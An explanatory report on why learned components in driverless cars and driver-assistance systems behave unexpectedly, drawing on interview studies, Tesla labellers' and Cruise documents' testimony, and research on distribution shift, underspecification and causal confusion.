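# Autonomy Engineers' Concerns About Unpredictable Learned Systems

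## What is a learned system, and what does it mean to call one unpredictable?

A learned system is a machine that gets at least part of its behaviour from training on data. Examples include driverless taxis, self-driving trucks, drones and many newer robots. Most of them combine ordinary software, in which engineers specify what should happen, with learned components, whose behaviour comes from examples. A typical learned component is the software that detects pedestrians in camera images. Many people who build and test these machines worry that such components will act in ways nobody foresaw in changing environments such as streets, building sites or the sea.

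The insiders who share this worry include current and former engineers, test staff, labellers who mark up training images by hand, safety managers and executives. They have different vantage points. A labeller spends the day looking at odd images, while an executive sees the crash statistics and has to sell the product.

Standards bodies have had trouble defining learned components. Nolte, Salem and colleagues, some of whom work for the vehicle makers MAN and Mercedes-Benz, compared the official definitions in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). They found the European Union's definition of an AI system so broad that any sufficiently complex rule-based program could qualify. They preferred the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, which says an AI model makes predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". That definition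 still covers older expert systems, which draw logical conclusions from a store of facts. The insiders' worry is about the narrower group of systems trained on data.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together drive a vehicle without a human driving it. Many cars that can steer themselves have only driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road safety regulator, separates the two using a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car can both steer and brake at once, but a human must stay fully engaged in the driving. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no such human within its limited domain, and a Level 5 car would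 need none anywhere. Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. A prototype with a safety operator aboard, a trained person who supervises the test vehicle and can take over, also counts.

Driver assistance differs from automated driving in who has to catch a mistake. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes for a whole trip. However much of the driving it does, it is still driver assistance, because the driver remains responsible and must be ready to step in at once. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which sets rules for assistance systems, warns that the better such a system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise. A driverless car has no driver to catch its mistakes. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for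 automated driving systems, which require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026).

Every such system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, mentions limits of geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A taxi service might run only on the mapped streets of one city and stop when it snows.

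A domain limits where and when the car drives, but does much less to limit what happens there, because a street is a dynamic environment, which changes while the car is acting and partly in response to it. To drive safely, the software has to forecast the movements of many objects at once. The National Academies point out in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that these forecasts depend on social conventions as well as the laws of physics.

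### One lane closure, from sensors to steering

Suppose a road crew is closing the right-hand lane of a city street. Three cones are standing, a worker is carrying the fourth, and a driverless taxi is approaching in that lane. Such closures are common. *Capability spotlight* (Li, 2022), written by the head of software engineering at the self-driving truck developer Aurora, reports that the company's vehicles met about 40 construction sites a week between Dallas and El Paso. It splits a highway closure into nine steps, including recognising that the lane ends, finding a gap in the next lane, passing the work zone while allowing for people and stray cones, and moving back afterwards. *Navigating construction*, by Kodiak, adds that the company's self-driving trucks also encounter new lane lines, which crews often paint without covering the old ones.

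The taxi first uses its **sensors**: cameras capture colour and text, lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a driverless taxi needs all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map, which may still show an open lane where the cones now stand. Engineers have generally used classical statistics to locate the car on its map. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) found that Autoware and Apollo, two driving systems with public code, both use versions of the Kalman filter, a formula that weights each reading by its reliability, to combine satellite, motion and lidar readings.

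**Perception** turns sensor data into a description of the scene, including objects such as cones, people and parked trucks. It is the most thoroughly learned of the driving jobs. Programmers once had to specify by hand which edges and textures to look for, but deep learning networks learn features from examples. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the National Academies. Some systems still use hand-written geometry. Autoware, for example, fits L-shapes to lidar points to find the corners of vehicles, alongside its trained networks. Aurora's software represents a row of cones as a "blockage region", equivalent to a solid wall, so that the truck does not try to drive between them.

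Waymo divides the work between a fast module and a slower model. The fast module breaks the scene into individual objects. When something appears from behind a parked car, "milliseconds really matter", Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The slower model, trained on images and text, interprets the scene as a whole, which could help if the worker with the cone starts waving traffic through.

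**Prediction** forecasts where each person and vehicle will go over the next several seconds, such as whether the worker will step into the left lane and whether the van in that lane will leave room. In *DriverlessEd Chapter 7* (2023), the robotaxi developer Motional described recalculating each object's likely path ten times a second. The simplest hand-written method extends an object's current motion in a straight line, which works for the van but badly for the worker. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) reported that neural networks were already replacing most such rules across the industry. The change is uneven, and *Scalpel* (2025), a paper on testing the deep-learning software underlying driving systems, still lists trajectory prediction among the rule-based modules that use the output of trained perception.

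**Planning** chooses the taxi's own path, such as whether to stop, wait for the van, or move left now. Engineers long wrote this part by hand, and in the open platforms they largely still do. Jung and colleagues counted 7 driving scenarios and 14 traffic rules in Autoware's planner, and 12 scenarios and 9 traffic rules in Apollo's. A lane closure is hard to handle with such lists, because a rule to stay between the painted lines conflicts with cones that spill across them.

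Several leading companies now let a learned component propose the path, but put limits around it. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a planner that proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and then ranks them. Aurora also builds in "invariants", which are clear traffic rules that every driver must obey. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a trained model generates the path and a separate onboard layer verifies it. This layer is a runtime check, a part of the onboard system that can reject or override a proposed action. Waymo's check is partly learned, although it tests each path against hard physical limits and traffic law.

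**Control** converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and here classical engineering dominates. Autoware and Apollo both manage speed with a PID controller, which fits on one line:

correction = K₁ × (current error) + K₂ × (accumulated error) + K₃ × (rate of change of the error)

If the taxi is going 2 km/h too fast as it nears the cones, the error is 2 km/h, and three constants determine how sharply it slows. An engineer can read those constants, change one and work out the effect.

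An end-to-end system replaces this chain with one trained network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla moved to such a design in 2024, when version 12 of its software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. Researchers also use the term more loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, includes systems with distinct internal parts, as long as engineers train those parts together around the final driving behaviour. Engineers disagree about whether one large network is harder to predict than a chain of modules.

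### Training, and why nobody can read the result

A neural network, the usual kind of learned component, is a long calculation. It multiplies the input numbers (the brightness of each pixel, for example) by other numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this through many layers. Before training, the parameters are close to random, so the output is useless.

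Training adjusts them. Suppose a labeller has drawn a box around an object and marked it "cone", and the network gives "cone" a score of 0.2 where the right answer is 1. A formula, the loss, turns that gap into a single number, L. The training program then works out, for each parameter w, whether raising or lowering it would shrink L, and shifts it slightly in that direction:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

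Here η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as w changes. After many such steps on many images, the network scores cones well, including cones that were not in the training images.

The network learns to make driving decisions through the same procedure, with a different measure of error. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases. In imitation learning, the network predicts what a human driver did in a recorded situation, and the loss grows with the difference between the prediction and the driver's action. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, often in simulation, and training favours whatever behaviour earns reward. The taxi might earn a reward for passing the road crew smoothly and a penalty for clipping a cone. Engineers still choose the shape of the network, the data, the loss and the rewards, but they do not write the response to a half-finished row of cones,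 which results from the training calculations.

This is why an engineer can't learn what the taxi will do by reading its code. In a hand-written planner, an engineer can search for the word "cone", find the rule and read it. A trained network's code only multiplies and adds, over and over. Whatever it learned about cones is stored in its parameters, mixed in with everything else it learned. Nolte and colleagues write that such models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, and call the result a "factual black box for engineers". Engineers can still run the network on any scene and record the output. Some designs also expose intermediate results. Waymo's model, for example, produces explicit objects and road layouts, partly so that other software can check them. But unlike a rule that an engineer can read, a test result doesn't cover scenes that nobody has tried.

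### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People use the word for four different things, and arguments about driverless cars often slide from one to another.

A network with fixed parameters gives the same output for the same input, unless its designers have added a random draw, as some path generators do. Parallel processors can also introduce small differences. "Unpredictable" in the everyday sense of random, as with dice, therefore describes learned components rather badly. A driverless car doesn't normally change its own parameters on the road. Waymo retrains its software away from the vehicles, tests the new version in simulation and installs it only after a safety review. Nolte and colleagues treat systems that keep learning while in use as a separate category with its own problems.

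A system's output can also be **fixed but impossible for engineers to foresee**. Suppose the taxi's perception system labels the worker, who is bent over and half hidden behind a stack of cones, as another cone. Engineers could replay the recording a hundred times and get the same mistake every time, so it isn't random, but nobody knew of it until the taxi met that worker. Such cases tend to arise where the street differs from the training data (distribution shift) or among the vast number of situations that are each rare but together common (the long tail).

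**A small change in input can cause a large change in output** because of the nonlinear steps inside a network. Nolte and colleagues explain that this is a drawback of the same steps that let the network fit almost any pattern. Suppose the software reports a cone only when its score passes 0.5. If a passing shadow lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.48, the cone drops out of the scene description and the planner receives an open lane. The National Academies cite a 2018 experiment in which researchers put a few stickers on stop signs and a trained model classified the signs as speed limit signs. The researchers had designed the stickers to cause that error, so the result shows that such weak points exist but not how often ordinary dirt or shade would trigger one.

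A car can be unpredictable **to other road users**, even when its engineers can predict what it will do. A taxi that brakes hard for every cone may be predictable to the engineers who wrote its braking rule but still alarm the cyclist behind it. Learning can reduce this problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that networks trained to imitate people learn the unwritten conventions of traffic, such as how to merge and when to yield, and so move more as other drivers expect.

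When insiders call a learned component unpredictable, they mostly mean that engineers cannot foresee its output, or that a slight change in input can produce a very different output. Nolte and colleagues found these themes throughout the technical literature on assuring AI-based systems, under the names "black box", "explainability" and "robustness". Waymo similarly complains that it is hard to understand how pure end-to-end networks reach a decision.

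Nolte and colleagues also warn against blaming learning for every surprise. In their hypothetical case, a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles and the car is going too fast to stop. They trace the fault to the specification, which omitted hidden areas where a pedestrian might be standing. A planner written entirely by hand from that specification would have the same gap.

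## Who in the industry has raised the concern, and what do they say?

Engineers, safety operators and labellers have described driving systems that behaved unexpectedly. The engineers and operators mostly spoke to academic researchers, who withheld their names, and the labellers spoke to journalists. Internal documents from the safety staff of one robotaxi company also reached the press, though the staff had not intended to speak publicly.

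### Engineers who cannot finish the specification

A car maker normally writes requirements for a part, builds it and tests it against them. In *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues asked what happens to this process when the part is a learned perception system. Between December 2021 and April 2022, they held seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies, including product owners, test engineers, system architects and machine-learning engineers. They recruited participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, then sorted the transcripts by theme.

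Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed the problem of turning a broad goal into detailed requirements. For example, if the goal is not to hit pedestrians, an engineer can work out roughly how accurately the system must detect people, but someone then has to decide how precisely labellers must draw boxes around people in the training images. One participant said that this depends on how the software works, so the developers have to translate the requirement again, and parts of it get lost. Another thought it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". That participant's team starts from a rough aim, such as driving a certain route, builds something, and finds out from testing how the car ought to behave.

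Rare situations also make the data hard to specify. One participant said that cars "will end up in situations that no one could predict", and doubted that neural networks would handle them as well as people do. Images of animals are hard to find in recorded drives. Even when a rare case turns up, labellers may disagree about it, for example about which lane a car is in when it is halfway through a lane change. Engineers can measure the sharpness of an image, but another participant said that sharpness isn't linearly related to the network's performance. A third participant had seen small errors in a learned component lead to "complete degradation of the entire system".

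The participants also had trouble saying when a learned system is good enough. One complained that ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, requires a function to always be correct and doesn't allow for statistical targets. Engineers run learned systems through huge numbers of simulated scenarios and analyse the scores, but some participants doubted that the scores would hold on a real road. When a score is poor, engineers often can't tell which module caused it. One described modules that may each work as intended but produce "some kind of strange behavior" in combination. Another engineer said "we're just trying to get the whole thing working first", and engineers tend to leave working out why a network behaves as it does until later.

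These people were answering researchers' questions about requirements and quality in their work, so they described practical difficulties more than they expressed alarm. The group format may have hidden some disagreements, and Habibullah and colleagues report that opinions within the groups were fairly harmonious. Three of the nine authors worked at Zenseact or Kognic, two companies in the field.

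*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), a newer study, suggests that the difficulty persists. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They count 13 companies, although their list of interviewees names 11, including Volvo, Scania and Cruise. They use "requirements debt" to mean a growing backlog of requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous or out of date.

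The debt builds up through retraining. Suppose a written requirement covers how far away the system must recognise a road worker, and after retraining the model also starts to forecast where the worker will step next. Nobody has written down how accurate that forecast must be or how many seconds ahead it should reach, so no test checks it, and the next update arrives before anyone adds those requirements. Saeeda and Abraham blame retraining outpacing the paperwork more than negligence. A machine-learning engineer from Cruise told them that a new model is allowed to do worse at something if an improvement elsewhere justifies it.

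The idea of debt came from the researchers, who applied it to what the interviewees told them, and some of the quotations support it only loosely. For instance, their discussion of how written requirements drift away from learned behaviour opens with an interviewee who says only that a good perception system must track objects in three dimensions and predict where they will go. The interviews are better evidence that requirements keep changing than that the changes have made any particular car less safe.

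### Updates that bring new faults

Safety operators are among the first people to ride with a new version of the software. In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) individually interviewed 26 operators from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022. All had supervised Level 3 or Level 4 vehicles. One recalled an update with "many strange problems" that the engineers could not explain. Another said that engineers describe a new version only roughly and don't know when it might malfunction. A third tested a car that an engineer had declared fixed, and almost hit an obstacle.

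Operators learn to anticipate what a car will do by riding in it, which one said took about a year. They have to adjust their expectations whenever the software changes. Twenty-four of the 26 operators said supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Twenty-one preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's own decision might be correct. Some companies wanted operators to intervene at the first sign of trouble, while others asked them to hold back so that engineers could record what the car did next.

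Operators are well placed to notice odd behaviour but not to explain it. Most had no technical background, and Chu and colleagues found that they tended to suspect the hardware before the algorithms. A "strange problem" might therefore come from a faulty sensor rather than from training. Some of their complaints even describe predictable faults, such as a problem that kept happening at the same intersection after one operator had reported it several times. The operators also had personal reasons for caution, since Chinese law held them responsible for the car's traffic violations and eight of them said their companies might punish or dismiss them after an accident.

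Former Tesla labellers gave a similar account of updates. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine of them and a former Tesla self-driving engineer for an investigation published in May. Two of the former staff said that each update to FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system, improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. Two large screens in the company's Utah office showed the number of miles between driver interventions. One former employee said the figure would "go up and down like the stock market".

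### What the labellers saw

Seven of the nine labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. The labellers marked good and bad driving in video from customers' cars and passed problems on to engineers. Reuters did not see the videos, so its account depends on what the labellers remembered.

| What the former Tesla staff described to Reuters | How many described it |
|---|---|
| Cars regularly speeding | 5 |
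| Special teams working on the failure to recognise school buses | 5 |
| Cars hitting animals at speed without braking | 3 |
| Drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had missed people in crosswalks | 2 |
| Near-misses with children | 2 |
| Cars failing to avoid construction zones, in one case nearly striking workers | 2 |

Former staff also described cars that failed to brake on freeway off-ramps, including one that hit a concrete wall. A group nicknamed the "trauma team" handled footage of near-misses with pedestrians, which most other staff were not supposed to see.

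Some of these failures can hardly have surprised Tesla. One labeller saw cars regularly exceed the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after the company introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max", and engineers treated speeding as a low priority. A campaign group had publicised the school bus problem in Super Bowl advertisements in 2023 and 2024. A better example of an unforeseen failure occurred when light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a car's camera and shut FSD down. Tesla started a project on sunlight after a video of the incident appeared on social media. Four former employees said new labelling projects often began in response to a post or a news report.

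The labellers also described how Tesla prepared for its robotaxi launch in Austin in June 2025. Staff filmed the service area for months beforehand, and labellers marked up the video so the software could handle particular streets. The Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch. "You can't get creative outside of that," one labeller said of the restricted zone. Four of the former staff thought expanding the service safely could take years.

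Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Two senators then asked the road safety regulator NHTSA to examine the company's safety statistics. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) relies on the Reuters investigation, so it is not separate evidence. In July a fired Tesla manager sued, alleging that the company had overextended its safety operators (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*).

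### Cruise's internal documents

In November 2023, the news site The Intercept reported on internal safety documents from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, about children and holes in the road. According to TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, Cruise staff worried that the cars might drive too fast near children, and the company lacked data on situations involving them. After simulating one encounter, staff wrote that they could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit the child.

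Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* quotes a safety assessment in which staff warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 miles per hour, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Because the car detected the dummy, a failure of perception cannot fully explain the collision. The software may have recognised the dummy too late, or the planner may have responded badly.

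Cruise's cars became worse at identifying children while engineers were trying to fix the problem, according to Futurism. The company also ran fewer driverless cars during the day, when more children are about. According to extracts from The Intercept's article, Cruise judged that this had lowered the overall risk, although it did not fix the underlying weakness.

Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser told TheStreet that the story misrepresented the company's practices. Cruise also argued that its vehicles had beaten a human benchmark in tests of critical collision-avoidance scenarios involving children, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* (2023). Futurism noted that no Cruise car was known to have hit a child. NHTSA had already opened an investigation into whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians, and it asked the company for more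 data in *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023).

The documents are stronger evidence than the labellers' memories, because safety staff wrote them for colleagues and had no reason to exaggerate for the public. But journalists chose the passages, and a safety team is supposed to write down the worst things that could happen. A company with no such memos might have looked less carefully. The case against Cruise is that it knew of the weakness and kept its driverless cars on the road.

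### Restricting the domain or generalising

When Cruise cut its daytime driving, it followed a standard safety-engineering practice of avoiding conditions that a machine handles badly. Machine-learning engineers are more likely to collect data on those conditions and retrain. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) describes a discussion of this difference among members of the committee that produced the National Academies' report on machine learning in safety-critical systems. Its chair, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, said that safety engineers "restrict the domain to achieve a certain safety performance". In machine learning, by contrast, the aim is a model that generalises across all environments.

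Pappas also said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. In a million decisions, 97 percent accuracy means 30,000 errors, while a one-in-a-billion error rate means 0.001 on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the practical gap, because a car reassesses the scene many times a second and can usually recover from a single missed frame.

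Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, has said that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, and safety engineers on the worst case. If one pedestrian in every hundred in a test set is a small child at dusk, a system that detects only 60 percent of those children but 99.4 percent of everyone else still scores 99 percent overall.

Pappas and Dietterich are academics, but some of the engineers whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed had encountered the same divide at work. One said the biggest clash was between control engineers, who want to test in a real vehicle, and software companies, which start from data. Others accepted lower speeds, or automation in fewer situations, in return for safety. The National Academies concluded that bringing machine learning up to safety-engineering standards would require changes in training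 and engineering practice, and less attention to how an algorithm performs in isolation.

Company strategies also reflect this divide. Waymo maps a city in detail before launching there. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called such localised solutions "quite fragile" and described Tesla's system as a "generalized AI solution" that needs no high-precision local maps. Maps do go out of date, which supports his point about fragility. But if the former labellers are right about Austin, Tesla also narrowed the range of conditions its system had to handle when it began carrying passengers without a driver.

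### Insiders who think the worry is overstated

Tesla's leaders have made the boldest safety claims. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. At a shareholder meeting that November, the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure, and Musk presented a chart showing 85 percent fewer crashes. He added that Tesla "almost" felt comfortable letting drivers text at the wheel.

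They argue that crash rates matter more than clips of strange driving. That reasoning is sound, because a car that makes odd mistakes could still crash less often than a person does. But when Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind Tesla's figures, ten called the results misleading marketing. Among other problems, Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that included milder crashes. Tesla's cars also had human drivers who were supposed to correct the software's mistakes, so even a perfect comparison would not show how the software drives alone. Six months after Musk's remark, Tesla still had not allowed drivers to text.

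Some engineers gave reasons for calm other than a company's crash statistics. The participant who criticised ISO 26262 pointed out that ordinary electronics don't work perfectly every time either. On this view, machines have never been perfectly reliable, and learned components make that harder to ignore. Engineers should therefore set statistical targets for learned components as they would for any other part.

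Another participant in the same study relied on redundancy. If several algorithms look for pedestrians using different sensors, they are very unlikely to all miss the same person. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases. But the mistakes may not be independent. If engineers trained both detectors on data with no wheelchair users, both may miss the same wheelchair user. Participants therefore recommended different methods and, ideally, different datasets for the parallel systems. One warned that the extra sensors and computers cost money and drain the battery.

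Some safety operators became more confident with experience. One was scared to get into the car at first, but after a few days said it had "exceeded my expectations". Another felt much better about the work after moving from a company whose cars often braked abruptly to one whose cars drove smoothly. But a third, who had expected the cars to drive as well as they did on television, found it impossible to relax in one.

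### How far insiders can be trusted

Labellers see an unrepresentative sample of driving. A labeller who reviewed 100 clips a day, all selected because something went wrong, would see 100 failures a day whether the fleet had driven ten thousand miles or ten million. The clips show that the failures happened but not how often. Selection can also hide problems, because Tesla's labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them and may have missed the worst ones.

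The nine labellers had also all left the company and agreed to talk to reporters. Even if Reuters had picked them at random, finding that seven of the nine distrusted the system would be consistent with anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent of all labellers distrusting it, at a 95 percent confidence level. Some may have held grudges, since former staff described monotonous work, low pay and constant turnover. The fired manager who is suing Tesla has an even more direct interest in the outcome.

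Outside evidence makes some of their claims more credible. Reuters lists a federal investigation into at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility. This fits the labellers' account of sunlight obscuring cameras. The only evidence for other claims, such as the near-misses with children, is the former employees' accounts.

Executives have the most to gain from criticizing rival designs. Musk's attack on Waymo's maps helps sell Tesla's approach, and Waymo's public criticism of "black box" designs helps sell its own. Either company may be right about the other's weakness, but the criticism is best judged by the technical reasons given for it. An admission that hurts the speaker's own company deserves more weight, which is one reason the Cruise documents matter.

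The most convincing testimony concerns updates, because it comes from people with very different jobs and interests. Chinese safety operators, Tesla labellers and Cruise's internal documents all described new software that introduced faults or made an existing weakness worse. The Cruise engineer whom Saeeda and Abraham interviewed treated such trade-offs as a normal part of the job. None of this testimony shows how often an update makes a car more dangerous overall. The engineers in the study by Habibullah and colleagues might have had relevant figures, but confidentiality rules prevented them from disclosing even their systems' accuracy targets.

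## Why can a trained component do something its builders did not expect?

Safety operators and labellers could often tell that a car had behaved strangely, but rarely why. Some of this behaviour comes from the way networks learn, and researchers can reproduce it in experiments. Training rewards a network only for giving the right answers on its examples. Engineers hope that whatever produced those answers will also work on the road, but sometimes it doesn't.

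### Distribution shift and the long tail

A network that learned from daytime drives may still work at night, but nothing in its training guarantees it. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured how much worse networks drive under this and other distribution shifts. They trained small networks to drive from camera images and tested them in a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives and updates the view as the network steers. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and the network succeeded if nothing ended the run early.

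| Change from the training conditions | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Country roads to city streets | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Cars to animals on the road | 10% |
| Dry weather to rain | 7% |

The effects of individual changes did not simply add up. Moving from country to city and from day to night together lowered performance by 29 percent, slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because city lights make edges visible again. But moving from spring days to summer nights lowered it by 81 percent. An engineer who has tested each change separately therefore can't predict their combined effects, and even the study's coarse categories allow 96 combinations.

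A small change in conditions can make a trained component behave unexpectedly. A drone that learned to race by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, according to the National Academies. But human champions easily beat it on a slightly different track.

One unusual object can also cause trouble in familiar conditions. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus. The model had also discarded lidar data that showed the bus correctly. The article warns that a fleet could have similar problems whenever it moves to a city with different buses.

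Engineers can add articulated buses to the training data, but the long tail contains many other rare things. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, such as a mattress in the road or a worker waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind on average once in 10 million miles. Each is extremely rare, but the car meets one or another of them about every 1,000 miles. If they turn up at random, then after m miles of data:

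share of kinds still unseen = exp(−m / 10,000,000)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. After 10 million miles, the unseen share is 1/2.718, or about 37 percent, which is roughly 3,700 kinds. Together these turn up about 3,700 times in the next 10 million miles, or about once every 2,700 miles.

| Miles of data | Kinds still unseen | The car meets a new kind about every |
|---|---|---|
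| 10 million | 3,700 | 2,700 miles |
| 20 million | 1,350 | 7,400 miles |
| 50 million | 67 | 148,000 miles |

Real streets are harder than this example because some situations are far rarer than others. If there are another 10,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion miles, 95 percent of them are still unseen after 50 million miles, and the car meets a new one about every 105,000 miles. By then, most of the new situations it meets come from this rarer group.

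The calculation shows how often a car has to cope with something new, but the car need not fail each time. A network that has never encountered a mattress may still steer around one because it has learned to avoid solid objects in general. The main dispute is over how well learned components generalise in this way.

### Underspecification

Training data may fail to settle what a network learns even about familiar objects. Take a tiny network that recognises cones by adding two numbers:

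score = a × (1 if the object is orange) + b × (1 if it is cone-shaped)

Suppose every cone in the training images is both orange and cone-shaped, and nothing else in them is orange or cone-shaped. Any colour weight a and shape weight b that add up to 1 then give perfect results. If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.1, training raises both by the same amount, because the two features always appear together, and stops at 0.6 and 0.4. If a starts at 0.1 and b at 0.3, training stops at 0.4 and 0.6. Both networks get perfect scores on any test that uses images from the same roads. Now suppose two taxis, each using one of these networks, approach a cone that the sun has bleached white. The network that relies more on colour gives it a score of 0.4, and the one that relies more on shape gives it 0.6. If the software reports a cone only when the score is above 0.5, only the taxi that relies more on shape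 stops.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the test allow many different solutions and chance decides which one the engineers get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed it in full-sized networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with the same code and images, changing only the random seed, the number that sets chance elements such as the starting parameters. On the usual test the copies averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points.

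The researchers then gave the networks harder versions of the same images. On heavily pixelated ones, the average score fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large as on the usual test. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart. A network's score on the usual test hardly predicted its score on the harder ones. On a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, any two networks disagreed about half the time.

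This could partly explain why insiders found that updates brought new faults. Retraining might replace one hidden rule with another while the main score stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues didn't test cars. In their closest case, ten near-identical models for eye scans differed more from one another on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

The usual tests of driving software can also miss large differences in behaviour. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of an end-to-end system at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Measured against recorded expert driving, one version's planned paths were off by an average of 1.45 metres and another's by 1.43. Both versions then drove 220 short routes, each containing one difficult scenario, in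 closed-loop simulation, where the simulated world reacts to the car. One completed 36 percent of the routes and the other 57 percent. The two had different designs, so chance alone does not explain the gap, but a team that relied on the recorded drives would have thought them equally good.

### Causal confusion

A network can also learn to rely on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to brake by imitating a human driver. Its camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many video frames, so the light predicts it very well. But once the network is driving by itself, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the network never starts to brake. If engineers cover the dashboard,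 the network drives better despite having less information, because it has to use something else, such as the pedestrian ahead.

The mathematics of cause and effect separates observing a light from switching it on:

P(driver brakes | the light is on) is close to 1

P(driver brakes | somebody switches the light on) is no higher than usual

In the recorded drives, the lights came on only because somebody braked, so the recordings alone cannot separate these two probabilities. De Haan and colleagues therefore proposed experimenting, either by letting candidate networks drive and comparing the results or by asking an expert what to do in carefully chosen situations.

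The dashboard light is hypothetical, but information about a car's own recent movements can cause the same problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that received the car's past positions was better at predicting what the human driver would do, but it drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other network, and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). The collision counts varied too much for the exact ratio to mean much, but the shorter distance and greater number of human interventions also indicate worse driving.

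A network trained to imitate a human driver can score well by repeating the driver's previous action. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second and the driver presses or releases the brake six times a minute. In 594 of each minute's 600 steps, the driver does the same thing as one step earlier. A network that always copied the previous action would be right 99 percent of the time but would never begin to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem. In a related failure, the inertia problem, a network learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

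Recent studies still find such shortcuts. Holtz and colleagues found that their weaker planner drew heavily on distant parts of the scene, many of them hidden or irrelevant, and they suspect that it had memorised landmarks. Charts of a network's attention can mislead, but the team also tested the planner more directly by blocking its access to the far left and right of its map, without retraining it. Its success rate rose from 36 to 41 percent, while its average error on recorded drives did not change.

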